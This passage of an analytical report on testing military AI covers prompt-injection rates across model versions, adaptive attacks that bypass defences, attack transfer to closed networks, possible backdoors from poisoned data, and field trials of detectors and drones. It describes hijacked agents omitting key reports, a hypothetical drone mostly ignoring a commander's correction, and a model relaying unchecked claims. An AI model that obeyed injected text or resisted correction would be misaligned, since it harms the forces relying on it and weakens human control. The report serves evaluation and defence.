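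A single-attempt rate is also a poor measure of the risk from an attacker who can keep trying. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how success against Opus 4.5 grew with the number of attempts, and VentureBeat gives similar figures for its successor, Opus 4.6. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which came out in July 2026. The tests differed, so only the last two rows are directly comparable.

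| Model and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, strong attacks | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10, 63% within 100 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
| Opus 4.6, restricted coding task, no safeguards | 0% | 0% within 200 |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |

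The measured success rate for attacks on Opus 4.5 was 63 per cent within 100 attempts. It would have been more than 99 per cent if every attempt had an independent 4.7 per cent chance of success. Attacks probably failed almost every time on some tasks and succeeded quickly on others, so an enemy who learned which tasks were weak would do much better than the average.

On the Gray Swan benchmark, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts in 16.5 per cent of cases against Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and in 20.0 per cent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* also reports that no attack on Opus 5 succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Even if those scenarios were a fair sample of what attackers try, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 2.3 per cent. The article adds that OpenAI admitted in December that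 prompt injection may never be fully solved.

A model that does well on one test may not do well on another. In a further test without safeguards, described in the system card Anthropic published with Opus 5 to report on the model, attacks succeeded 3.7 per cent of the time against Opus 5 and 0.93 per cent against the company's Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 did worse on the Gray Swan benchmark, with 5.9 per cent within 15 attempts, compared with 2.0 per cent for Opus 5. Similarly, the satellite models that Lehmann and colleagues compared changed rank when the images became cloudy.

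Attack success can also depend on whether the model reasons at length before answering. In the system card's test, attacks on Opus 4.8 succeeded 31.5 per cent of the time with lengthy reasoning and 17.8 per cent without it. For Opus 5 the figures were 3.7 and 4.3 per cent. Most of these results come from Anthropic, which has an interest in how its models perform, though Claude models also had the lowest failure rates in the competition.

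### Defences when the attacker adapts

Developers can add safeguards around a model as well as train it to resist attacks. Anthropic tested several models in a web browser against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. Without safeguards, 8.0 per cent of attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded. An older set of safeguards reduced this only to 7.6 per cent, but an improved set reduced it to 1.4 per cent. The proportional reduction was smaller on the graphical interface in VentureBeat's report, where safeguards lowered the success rate within 200 attempts from 78.6 to 57.1 per cent.

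Independent defences have performed badly once attackers could adapt to them. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) cites one group that bypassed 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model break its own rules), and another that bypassed all eight it tried. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) partly explains why. Its attack program found text that worked against each defence by trial and error, and most of its attempts against one set of defences imitated the system's own instructions.

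Those defences had been trained on a fixed collection of attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* compares this with image recognition, where training on a fixed set of altered images soon failed, and meaningful protection came only from computing new attacks during training, as Mądry and colleagues did. Likewise, testing an agent against a stored list of known attacks can reveal that it is weak, but a perfect score does not show that it is robust.

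*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses* sets up a harder test, in which the attacker controls a pop-up on a web page but cannot change the user's task, the agent or the defence. The attacker can try the page on the defended agent for up to ten rounds, revising it after each round based on how the agent or the defence responded. According to the paper, such testing of web agents is still limited in scope.

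Another approach is to assume that some attacks will succeed and limit the damage. Dziemian and colleagues recommend designs that restrict what an agent may do and keep untrusted text away from the part that decides on actions. For example, an agent without permission to delete files cannot delete them, even if it reads a document containing instructions to do so. This helps less when the agent's job is to summarise, because a hijacked agent can leave out an important report without using any forbidden tool.

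### Changes between versions

When a developer replaces a model, some behaviour improves and some gets worse. According to Anthropic's system card, Opus 5 was more accurate than Opus 4.8 and cooperated less with misuse, but it made slightly more false factual claims. It ignored explicit constraints about as often as Opus 4.8. Early outside users reported that Opus 5 made confident claims it later withdrew, and that it sometimes gave worse results when they set it to work harder.

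The system card also shows that a test can miss part of a system. Some requests to Opus 5 go to the older Opus 4.8 when a safety filter intervenes, and this combination scored slightly worse on some measures of behaviour than Opus 5 alone. Anthropic's preliminary measurements suggested that Opus 5 can pass on claims from other agents without checking them. The company acknowledged that its testing had not properly covered such arrangements and plans to cover them. A military planning system that divides work among several agents would depend on those agents checking each other's claims.

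The change in resistance to prompt injection between models is hard to predict from their version numbers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol performed about as well as GPT-5.5, with failure rates of 20.0 and 20.8 per cent within 15 attempts. When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks from the competition, 45 per cent worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. However, the competition had included Gemini 2.5 Pro, so some of those attacks were designed for it.

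All of these figures are averages, and an army needs to know whether the new version can still do the army's own tasks. Testers of a detector can run both versions on the same image and compare the two answers. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so testers have to compare how often each version is right. If the old version answers a question correctly in 18 of 20 runs and the new one in 15 of 20, the difference could easily be chance. With 180 and 150 correct out of 200, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. Running each version 200 times on 100 questions means grading 40,000 answers, which is a lot to do within the Pentagon's 30-day target for deploying new models.

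### Tests proposed for command and control

The measurements so far concern civilian tasks such as email, web browsing and programming. In June 2026, however, the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which is meant to search intelligence and operational systems continuously and offer commanders options. The Pentagon promised rigorous testing. Richard and colleagues asked what such testing could prove. They surveyed methods and interviewed about a dozen experts but tested no agents, and they say classified programmes may already have solved some of the problems they describe.

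Their main advice is to make narrower claims, because no test could show that an agent is reliable in general. Testers might be able to show that it is reliable when advising one headquarters on supply, using a stated set of databases and tools. The table lists some of the methods they discuss and how developed each one is.

| Method | What testers do | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Run the same task many times with the same settings and memory, and measure how much the results vary | In use for civilian agents |
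| Step-by-step grading | Check each choice of tool and each action as well as the final answer | Civilian benchmarks exist |
| Memory comparison | Change only what the agent remembers and see whether it acts differently | Tried in research |
| Enforced rules | Block certain actions unless a person has approved them | Tried on commercial software in a narrow range of conditions |
| Planted errors | Insert a known error into a message between agents and follow it through the system | Long used in other engineering, proposed for agents |
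| Frozen twin | Keep a copy of the tested system and compare its answers with those of the system in service | Proposed for agents |
| Retest on changed behaviour | Reopen approval when the agent's behaviour moves beyond a set limit | Proposed, and nobody has validated the limits |

Step-by-step grading takes so much labour that researchers often use another language model as the judge. Richard and colleagues cite a study in which no judge performed well on every type of task. In another study, rewriting an agent's stated reasoning without changing its actions raised a judge's false-positive rate by up to 90 per cent. An enemy who can influence what an agent writes might therefore mislead the software that checks it. Richard and colleagues would use these judges to find cases worth a closer look, but not to certify a system.

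Testing each agent separately is not enough either. One agent may plan supply, another strikes and a third reconnaissance, and each plan may be sound on its own but place the same units in different locations. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment with two models that each complied with harmful requests less than 3 per cent of the time. An attacker who used both together got unsafe results 43 per cent of the time. The experiment did not involve a military system, but it shows why a red team should attack the combined system.

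Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, concentrates on whether a commander can still control an agent during a mission. He proposes six scores between 0 and 1, and the lowest of them becomes the overall score. As it falls, software outside the agent restricts what the agent may do, first to reversible actions and finally to a preset safe behaviour. Two of the scores depend on these measures:

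interpretation score = 1 − average distance between intended and understood meaning

correction ratio = actual change in behaviour ÷ intended change

The interpretation score is an average, so it can hide rare failures that an enemy could exploit. An agent that understands 95 of 100 orders perfectly and gets five completely wrong still scores 0.95. Sahoo does have a red team manipulate the context during this test, which would help find such failures. The formula also depends on a reliable measure of the distance between two meanings, which testers would still need.

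Sahoo illustrates the scheme with an invented mission in which eight drones watch a river crossing. An enemy feeds them false sensor data, and three of them conclude that an important target is nearby. The commander tells them to ignore it, but one drone moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time away, which gives it a correction ratio of 0.4. Dividing this by the required 0.6 gives a score of 0.67. The drone has mostly disregarded the order, but the alarm meant to catch this sounds only when the score is below 0.6. The restrictions take effect only because another score, for the gap between the agent's beliefs and the commander's, has fallen to 0.58.

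That belief score also falls when the agent is right and the commander is wrong, so an agent that always agreed with its commander would score perfectly.

Two other ideas in the paper look easier to try. One is to send the agent small, unimportant corrections that look like ordinary orders during a mission, and check that it obeys them. The other is to set a limit on irreversible actions and require the agent to stop and ask a person when it reaches that limit. Sahoo's scenario shows how the parts are meant to fit together, but its numbers are made up, so it provides no evidence that the thresholds work.

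### Closed military networks

An outsider cannot send an agent on a closed network hundreds of trial messages and study the replies, which removes much of the advantage attackers had in these experiments. But the purpose of an intelligence system is to take in material from the enemy's side, such as intercepted messages, captured documents and local news. Any of these can contain hostile text, which the network's security may treat as legitimate because an analyst put it there.

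An enemy can also practise attacks on commercial models, because the companies that supply GenAI.mil sell similar models to the public. In the competition, attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44 to 81 per cent of the time, while attacks that had beaten the weaker Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5. An enemy would therefore do best to practise on the most robust model available.

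These transfer rates are probably higher than an enemy would achieve against a closed network, because Dziemian and colleagues replayed each attack in the scenario it was written for. An enemy might not know what the staff had asked the agent to do or which tools it could use. But some attacks needed little adjustment to work in other scenarios. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

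Isolating an agent from outside networks protects better against theft than against deception. A hijacked agent on a closed network may have no way to send secrets out, but its summary could still omit a report of troops near a bridge, much as the agent in the competition hid the email about the deadline. The enemy would not see the summary and would have to guess from later troop movements whether the attack had worked. This would slow the enemy's efforts to improve the attack, but they could still plant the same text in many documents.

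A model trained on poisoned text from the public web could carry a backdoor into the closed network, where a captured document containing the trigger could activate it. Souly and colleagues' results make this conceivable, but these experiments have not shown that such a backdoor would survive a commercial developer's full training and then do serious harm.

Results from the developer's own product may not apply on a military network. Opus 4.5's 1.4 per cent failure rate in the browser test depended on Anthropic's improved safeguards, and an army that installed the model without them should expect a rate closer to 8 per cent in that test. A closed network can make updates easier to control if the contract lets the army keep the old version until it has tested the new one, but the old version keeps its known weaknesses in the meantime.

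An army could use a copy of the network to measure its exposure to hostile text in intelligence reports. A red team would add such text to old reports, and analysts would compare the agent's summaries and actions with those it produced from the clean versions. The test would be worth running once with a red team that knows everything about the system, to find the worst case, and once with a team that knows only what the enemy is likely to know.

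## Field trials and operational tests

A field trial tests the model together with its sensor, radio link, vehicle and crew. It can reveal faults that no experiment on stored images would find, but it is often hard to tell afterwards which part failed. Armed forces publish few results. Most public accounts come from officials' remarks or from journalists who saw internal documents, and they often leave out the number of attempts, which is needed to calculate a failure rate.

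### Maven against human analysts

The best-known figures come from tests by the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, which Bloomberg reported in 2024. Maven identified about 60 per cent of objects correctly, and human analysts working with the corps identified 84 per cent, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, a digest of Bloomberg's reporting. Nordot, which also credits Bloomberg, adds that the images were of various types. The corps probably had little reason to make Maven look bad. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) presents the corps's work with Maven as a success for cooperation between soldiers and technology companies.

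In August 2026, after the US had used Maven in its campaign against Iran, commentators in War on the Rocks still called these the most recent public test data. They wrote that nobody outside the programme could tell whether the gap had since closed, widened or reversed. A lower, unconfirmed score for snow also circulates, but their article does not repeat it.

The two percentages don't distinguish missed objects from misidentified ones. Software that misses 40 of 100 tanks and software that finds all 100 but calls 40 of them trucks could both score 60 per cent, though the first would leave a crew unaware of 40 tanks. The percentages also don't measure false alarms. With 100 separate objects for each side, the 24-point gap would have a margin of error of about 12 points either way, and with 1,000 it would be about 4.

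The National Academies expect users to judge AI by how well they did the job without it, so human analysts are a sensible standard. But analysts use Maven as a tool, and these figures compare its performance with theirs instead of measuring how well they perform with it. The analysts failed on 16 of every 100 objects. The published figures are consistent with Maven getting all or none of those 16 right, so the two together could in principle identify every object, or Maven could add nothing. The analysts would also need to know when to trust the software, because only one of the two was right on at least 24 of every 100 objects.

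Speed could matter more than accuracy. Suppose 1,000 images each contain one vehicle and the analysts have time for only 100 of them. They would find 84 vehicles, while the software would search all 1,000 images and find 600. The benefit depends on how many false alarms the software also raises.

### A missile detector that was confidently wrong

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental target recognition program that failed when its view changed. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported his account. The program at first worked with one sensor's slanted view of a single surface-to-surface missile, but then had to find several missiles in data from a different sensor that looked almost straight down. Simpson said it was then right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", although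 it estimated its accuracy at 90 per cent.

If 90 per cent was the program's average confidence, its wrong answers must have had high confidence too. Out of 100 answers, 25 were right. Even if its confidence in all 25 was 100 per cent, its confidence in the other 75 would have to average about 87 per cent for the overall average to be 90. A rule that sent every answer with less than 50 per cent confidence to an analyst would therefore have caught at most 27 per cent of the errors.

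The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once, so the experiment cannot show which change reduced performance. The angle is a plausible cause, since a steeper angle alone more than halved the best accuracy in the radar experiments by Liu and colleagues. Defense One says the program did well in perfect conditions, but it does not give a score for those conditions or the number of images, and it does not mention a control model trained on the vertical view.

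Military Times later wrote that the program scored 25 per cent "in real conditions". Defense One's report describes a change of sensor and angle but does not say the test took place in the field. It mentions no enemy trying to deceive the program, so the result is evidence about drift, although Defense One draws a lesson from it about deliberate deception.

Simpson blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should give up on such software. The obvious remedy is to collect images from more angles, but this is harder for an air force than for a maker of driverless cars, which can easily photograph pedestrians from all sides. Pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles are scarce, and armed forces mostly keep the overhead views they find useful. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images generated from real ones. Simpson's account does not include results for a program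 retrained on more angles or artificial images.

### The Marines and the cardboard box

In his 2023 book *Four Battlegrounds*, Paul Scharre recounts a story he heard from a DARPA official. Engineers spent several days training a detector on Marines walking around, then challenged eight Marines to approach it without being noticed. The detector missed all eight, including two who somersaulted, two who hid under a cardboard box, and one who dressed up as a fir tree.

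This account is an anecdote that reached the public second-hand, without a test report. It does not include how the detector performed that day on Marines who walked normally, so their tricks may not explain all of the failure. People are also more likely to retell a funny trial like this than one in which the software caught everyone.

Eight misses in eight independent attempts would suggest, with 95 per cent confidence, that the system detected fewer than about 31 per cent of people who tried such tricks. But the attempts were not independent, since some Marines moved in pairs, and the result would not indicate how often such tricks work against other detectors. If the story is accurate, it shows that soldiers without any knowledge of machine learning could fool a detector soon after its training.

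### Boats that stopped

The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025) reported on a May 2025 exercise in which the US Navy tried to launch 30 uncrewed boats. More than a dozen did not follow their instructions and automatically idled, according to a summary in The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. The boats used Lattice, software from the American arms maker Anduril that coordinates uncrewed vehicles. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown*, a blog post that draws on the Journal's report, says the drifting boats became a potential hazard to other vessels and that crews were still towing them to shore at 9 the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely, but its follow-up report complained that company representatives had misguided the military.

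Anduril blamed the stoppage on a software fault that it said it had fixed before testing resumed, according to Chomsky's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*. It argued that large exercises bring together systems built on different assumptions, and that these exercises should expose faults. According to TBPN Digest's *Anduril pushes back on WSJ "We Fail a Lot" hit piece* (2025), its founder, Palmer Luckey, objected that the Wall Street Journal had presented a boat's correct response to a faulty command as a failure.

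Luckey has a point that a single boat is usually safer stopping than guessing when it receives a command it cannot use. But more than a dozen boats stopping together can ruin a mission, and in war they would be easy targets. The public accounts do not establish whether the bad command came from a person, from Lattice or from another company's software. None of them suggests that a model misinterpreted sensor data.

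Two later accidents off California involved boats from other makers. On 23 June, an uncrewed boat capsized a support boat and threw its captain into the water, and the Navy ended the test early, according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The uncrewed boat, built by BlackSea Technologies, was under tow when somebody sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California*.

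In July, a boat made by Saronic stalled during another test. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a BlackSea boat hit it and vaulted over its deck. Dawn's *The US Navy is building a drone fleet to take on China* (2025), a Reuters report, cites one unnamed person with direct knowledge who attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software.

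The July collision is the one most likely to involve a perception error. The moving boat may have failed to recognise the stationary boat ahead, which would resemble the failures of the vehicle detectors. Alternatively, it may have recognised the boat but no order to turn reached the rudder, in which case better training images would not have helped. The unnamed person's account fits the second explanation better but does not rule out the first. After the collision, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomous software for some of the vessels. L3Harris stood by its product, and the Pentagon did not answer questions about the cause.

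### Which drone failures involved a model?

Reports about Anduril's aircraft also mix several kinds of fault. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* describes failures of two drones, the winged Altius and the small Ghost helicopter. The table also lists a launch problem that Chomsky describes and an accident with the uncrewed jet Fury that The Daily Upside and TBPN Digest mention.

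| Incident | Reported cause | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|
| Two Altius drones crash in Air Force tests in Florida, November 2025 | None given | Unknown |
| An Altius launch tube recoils dangerously during checks | Software | Software |
| Early Ghost drones struggle in Ukraine | Jamming of satellite navigation and misjudged terrain | Navigation under enemy interference |
| A Ghost X spins and crashes in Germany, January 2025 | Rotor | Mechanical |
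| Fury's engine suffers damage before a test flight, August 2025 | An object sucked into the engine | Mechanical |

None of the stated causes is an error by a machine-learning model. Jamming is the closest to an adversarial attack, but it prevents the drone from determining its position rather than making a model misread an image. These incidents are therefore weak evidence about detectors, though they show how often other problems can stop an AI-enabled weapon before its model affects the outcome.

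Anduril's trials and deployments provide more evidence about maintainability. The company says it fixed the launch-tube software and flew Altius successfully two days later. Adapting Ghost to jamming took much longer. Anduril sent about 40 Ghost drones to Ukraine early in the war that began in 2022, and an updated model, Ghost X, reached the front in December 2023. Its engineers worked alongside Ukrainian units to collect data and install updates, but a unit without a contractor nearby could not count on that support. The repair times come from Anduril, which has an interest in making them look short.

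Shannon Prior, an Anduril spokesperson, told Reuters that test failures are "natural – and intentional". Engineers should welcome failures during development, because a trial without any was probably too easy. But this defence is weaker for a product already in service. Anduril called Altius battle-ready and had shipped hundreds to Ukraine before the Florida crashes. On the day of the first crash, the Pentagon announced another purchase worth up to $50 million. That contract was partly for testing, so it does not mean that the Pentagon considered testing finished.

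Anduril also says that the reported failures are a tiny fraction of thousands of tests a year. Two crashes would be a failure rate of 10 per cent in 20 comparable flights, but 1 per cent in 200. Reuters could not establish how many Altius test flights had failed. Prior cited more than 2,000 flying hours without giving results, and routine flying would be weak evidence of performance in difficult launches. In Semafor's *Anduril CEO*, Brian Schimpf, the company's chief executive, blamed established contractors for the bad press. A count of flights and failures would be a better answer, even if he is right about the contractors' motives.

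Public information about European trials is also thin. DroneXL, citing the Financial Times, reports that Germany planned to award contracts worth up to €900 million for attack drones to Helsing, Stark and Rheinmetall, although one company's drones had failed badly in recent military trials. The report gives neither the cause of the failures nor the number of attempts, so readers cannot tell whether the fault lay in a guidance model, a radio or an airframe.

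### What the operational test office says is missing

*Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the fiscal year 2025 annual report from the U.S. operational test office (DOT&E), states that U.S. testers need more expertise in software integration and data analytics to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. The office plans to study the effect of recent staff cuts. The chapter contains no test results for an AI-enabled system.

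When the office calls for more "adversarial" testing, it means attempts to break into computers and networks. It wants more cyber red teams and more knowledge of how attackers and defenders use AI in such operations. That would help against an intruder who changes a detector's threshold. The chapter does not discuss patterns designed to fool a detector, poisoned training data or prompt injection, even though the Pentagon's manual requires tests against evasion and poisoning.

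Several of the shortages would still affect tests of target recognition. To improve tests against air defences, the office wants movable full-size copies of enemy air-defence vehicles, with realistic radar reflections and coatings and the camouflage and decoys that enemy crews typically use. Testers could also use these copies to count how many camouflaged vehicles a detector misses, because they would know where every copy stood, whereas armies in combat often never learn what was really there.

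For uncrewed systems, the office calls for test areas where several vehicles can operate together safely, with dedicated radio frequencies and recording instruments. The Navy's accidents show why this is useful, since testing one boat alone cannot reveal what happens when another company's boat stalls in front of it.

The office also wants a synthetic range for autonomous systems, in which testers connect the real software or hardware to simulated surroundings. They could then repeat a collision thousands of times without losing a boat. But a simulation's accuracy is limited by its model of the enemy, and the office warns that rivals are developing weapons faster than the Pentagon can build and validate detailed models of them. Recent shipboard electronic warfare programmes had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated.

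The office is asking for better facilities, so it has a reason to emphasize shortages, and its list covers missiles, submarines and satellites far more than AI. But the lack of vehicles and test areas would limit any realistic trial of a detector, even with capable testers.

### Enemies and crews who depart from the script

In a scripted trial, planners decide beforehand where the vehicles go and how they are hidden. This keeps people safe and lets testers repeat the same conditions with a new version of the software. But a script can leave out how a real enemy changes his methods after seeing what works, and how a real crew changes its use of the software after seeing what fails.

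Suppose a detector finds 90 per cent of uncovered vehicles but only 20 per cent of vehicles under a particular net. The script puts that net on one vehicle in ten, so the detector finds 83 per cent overall. After a week of war, the enemy has noticed which vehicles survive and puts the net on all of them. Now suppose that the crew, if free to circle back or check another sensor, finds half of the vehicles that the detector misses:

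| | Script, with nets on one vehicle in ten | Adapted enemy, with nets on every vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 83% | 20% |
| Detector and crew | 91.5% | 60% |

Testers who score only the detector in the scripted trial would report 83 per cent. A crew would score higher than that against the scripted enemy but lower against the adapted one. Adjusting the result for only the crew's effect or only the enemy's adaptation could make it less accurate.

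Crews can compensate only if they recognise a bad answer. Luke Cropsey, an Air Force official, argues in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* that people can catch AI's mistakes when the Air Force limits it to narrow tasks, because they still have a good sense of what the result should look like. This works less well when the software reports high confidence in wrong answers, as Simpson's program did. People who trust a machine too much may even accept its mistake over their own correct judgement.

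Planners need time to check AI-generated plans. In an Air Force exercise called DASH-2, AI tools wrote ten plans of attack in roughly eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to write three, according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can*. Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. If each check took five minutes, one planner would need 50 minutes to check all ten, about three times as long as the staff took to write theirs. Checking fewer plans or dividing the work would recover some of the speed advantage.

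The War on the Rocks article mentions a goal of using Maven for 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. One person checking them all would have 3.6 seconds per decision, and 50 people sharing the work would have three minutes per decision. A trial that gives analysts half an hour per target would therefore overstate how many errors they would catch at the intended speed.

Some users do not use software they doubt. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes earlier DARPA tests of AI assistants in fighter cockpits, in which at least one pilot switched the assistant off before it could help. This made sense if the software was bad, but if it was good, the pilot lost its benefit. A test that forced every pilot to keep the assistant on would not have shown that loss.

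Testers could separate these effects by running the same mission with and without a crew free to choose its own methods, and against both a scripted and a free opposing force. They would have to let the opposing force keep what it learned from one day to the next, and report each day's results separately. Thirty missions in each of the four combinations would total 120 for one version of the software.

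## Records of systems in service and the work of keeping them current

A trial covers one version of a model, but a system in service may run for years and go through dozens of versions. For each new version, units collect data in the field, analysts label the data, developers retrain the model, testers check it, an official approves it, and somebody installs it on every drone, ship or headquarters computer that uses it.

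### Six steps to an update

Suppose the army with the desert-trained detector wants a version that works in snow. The invented timetable below shows how the time for each step adds up.

| Step | Work | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Collect | Drone crews copy winter footage and send it to a base | 10 |
| Label | Five analysts mark the vehicles in 10,000 images | 8 |
| Retrain | Developers train a new version on the old and new images | 2 |
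| Retest | Testers compare both versions in the desert and on snow | 10 |
| Approve | An official accepts the risk of using the new version | 20 |
| Deliver | Units install it | 10 |

Labelling takes about eight days if each image takes two minutes and each analyst works eight hours a day. The whole update takes 60 days, and faster retraining shortens it very little when other steps take up most of that time. If the developers bought faster computers and retrained the model in an hour, the crews would still wait 58 days. Halving the approval time would reduce the wait to 50 days.

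Approval can take longer than all the other steps of an update combined. A new authorization to operate can take a year or more, according to War on the Rocks, so an army that needed one for each model might not get its snow detector until the following winter. The authorizing official can avoid this delay by approving the process that produces and tests updates instead of approving each model. The tests then matter more, because an update may reach the crews without any other review.

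A poor connection delays sending video back from the field more than it delays sending out an updated detector. An hour of drone video at 5 megabits per second is 2.25 gigabytes and would take five hours to send over a radio link of 1 megabit per second. A compact detector of 50 megabytes would take under seven minutes over the same link. Crews can save time by sending only the images in which they corrected the software, but those images will not include vehicles that both the software and the crew missed.

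Units out of contact keep the old version, so two versions may run on the same front for weeks. If every detection carries a version number, headquarters can treat reports from the older version with more caution. The army also has to protect the update, since an enemy who could swap the file could defeat the detector without camouflage nets or paint. A digital signature, which the drone checks before installing the file, makes such a swap much harder.

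### Mine detection in Project AMMO

The US Navy uses target recognition software to pick out possible mines in seabed scans from uncrewed underwater vehicles. Through Project AMMO (Accelerated Machine Learning for Maritime Operations), it sought a better way to monitor and retrain the software's models because existing systems had become unreliable after deployment, according to the vendor case study *U.S. Navy improves underwater mine detection with Domino Data Lab*.

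The project has run since 2022, according to Domino Data Lab, the San Francisco company that supplies its main software platform. The Navy worked with the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon. Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025) reports that Domino's platform connects tools from four other companies. The Navy's own developers create and refine the models, and the tools handle deployment and monitoring.

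The team tried the cycle in an exercise in autumn 2023. Commander Eli Ford, a Navy programme official whom ExecutiveBiz quotes, said that it collected sensor data, trained new models against a wider range of threats and returned updated models to the operators. The published times for an update differ:

| Account | Step | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Innovation Unit | Model update | 6 months | A few days | 97% |
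| Domino Data Lab | Retraining | 12 months | 6 days | 98% |
| Domino Data Lab | Deployment to vehicles | 6 months | 6 days | 97% |
| Vendor case study | Retraining | 12 months | 2 weeks | 96% |
| Vendor case study | Deployment to vehicles | 6 months | 2 weeks | 92% |

The Defense Innovation Unit's figures come from Verdict's report and agree with the six-day figure for deployment, since 3 per cent of six months is about five and a half days. The two-week figures may describe an earlier stage of the project or include more of the work. If deployment starts only after retraining ends, the total time fell from 18 months to between 12 days and four weeks.

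Some of that improvement probably had little to do with machine learning. Domino Data Lab says the team separated software updates from hardware updates. If a new model previously had to wait for the next change to the vehicle, ending that wait could save months even if training was no faster. The six-day deployment also cannot include a new authorization that takes a year, so either the Navy had already approved the process or the published time excludes approval. Domino says the project met strict accreditation requirements, which fits the first explanation better.

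All of these figures measure time, and a model updated every six days could still perform badly. They do not show how many mines an updated model finds, how often it mistakes a rock for a mine, or whether it still recognises the older types. Latent AI, one of the four other companies, quotes a user who said the team could update its models quickly while "remaining confident in their performance". That confidence is useful if it rests on good tests.

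Testing an update properly might take longer than making it. If a vehicle passes about 60 dummy mines and finds them all, testers can say with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than about 5 per cent in those conditions. To make the same claim separately for sand, mud and rock, they would need about 180. Testers could instead spend a few minutes running the model on stored sonar recordings, but those cannot include a type of mine the Navy has never scanned.

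Reliable labels are easier to obtain in mine hunting than in detecting vehicles from the air, because a mine on the seabed usually stays where it is. The Navy can send a diver or a second vehicle to check what the software found. Labelling is easier still in an exercise, because the organisers know where they laid the practice mines. In a real minefield, each check takes time and may be dangerous, so an update that took six days in an exercise could take longer in a war.

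In April 2025 the Navy awarded the project a further $16.5 million and widened it beyond mines, Axios reports. In 2026 the Navy awarded Domino a contract worth up to $99.7 million, according to Baird Maritime, which reports that the software could teach underwater drones to identify new types of mine in days. These contracts show that the Navy values faster updates, but they are not evidence of how accurate the updated models are.

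### Camouflage and seasons in Ukraine

Russian forces in Ukraine deliberately alter the appearance of their vehicles, and the surrounding terrain looks different from season to season. In March 2026 Ihor Matviyuk, director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because they are all camouflaged. His company builds semi-autonomous drones and deploys them at the front.

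His estimate is informal. He did not give the number of attempts, any dates or the frequency of Aero Center's software updates, so it is unclear whether frequent updates had failed to solve the problem or the company could not make them. Still, his admission is more credible than a sales claim, because a manufacturer has little reason to understate how well such software works. He said automatic targeting works better in large offensives where targets are not camouflaged.

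How quickly a model must be updated depends on how long conditions last. If conditions change every P days and an update takes T days, the model is out of date for a fraction T/P of the time, or all the time if T is longer than P. The table applies this to a 90-day season and to a hypothetical enemy who changes camouflage every 14 days.

| Time to update | Out of date, 90-day season | Out of date, 14-day camouflage |
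|---|---|---|
| 6 days | 7% | 43% |
| 60 days | 67% | 100% |
| 180 days | 100% | 100% |

An army that could update its models as quickly as AMMO's best figures would handle winter well, but its models would still be out of date almost half the time against an enemy that adapts quickly. It can do better with weather because it knows when winter is coming and can train on last year's footage, but it usually learns about a new kind of net only after the enemy has started using it.

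Some countermeasures also require new hardware, such as a different antenna or an additional sensor. Anduril, for example, responded to jamming with an updated aircraft, Ghost X.

Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to Military Times leaves the final decision to strike to a human operator, which reduces the companies' dependence on software updates. When the software misses a camouflaged truck, the operator may still see it and fly the drone there by hand. The recording of that flight then shows a kind of vehicle that the software misses, with its position marked by the operator's aim. A developer could use such recordings to retrain the software if someone saves them and sends them back.

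Operator correction is least reliable under jamming, because an operator who loses the video link cannot correct the software. The drone then has to rely on whichever version of the model it carries.

### Maven and the 13,000 targets

The largest public figures for a military AI system in use are for Maven, but they measure speed and volume. The United States used the Maven Smart System to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of Operation Epic Fury, its campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, later said that the operation had used Maven for strike missions against 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI*.

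Central Command (CENTCOM) ran the campaign. Its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) lists about 6,000 targets struck, and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) lists more than 11,000.

| Period | Targets | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | More than 1,000 |
| First 13 days | About 6,000 | About 460 |
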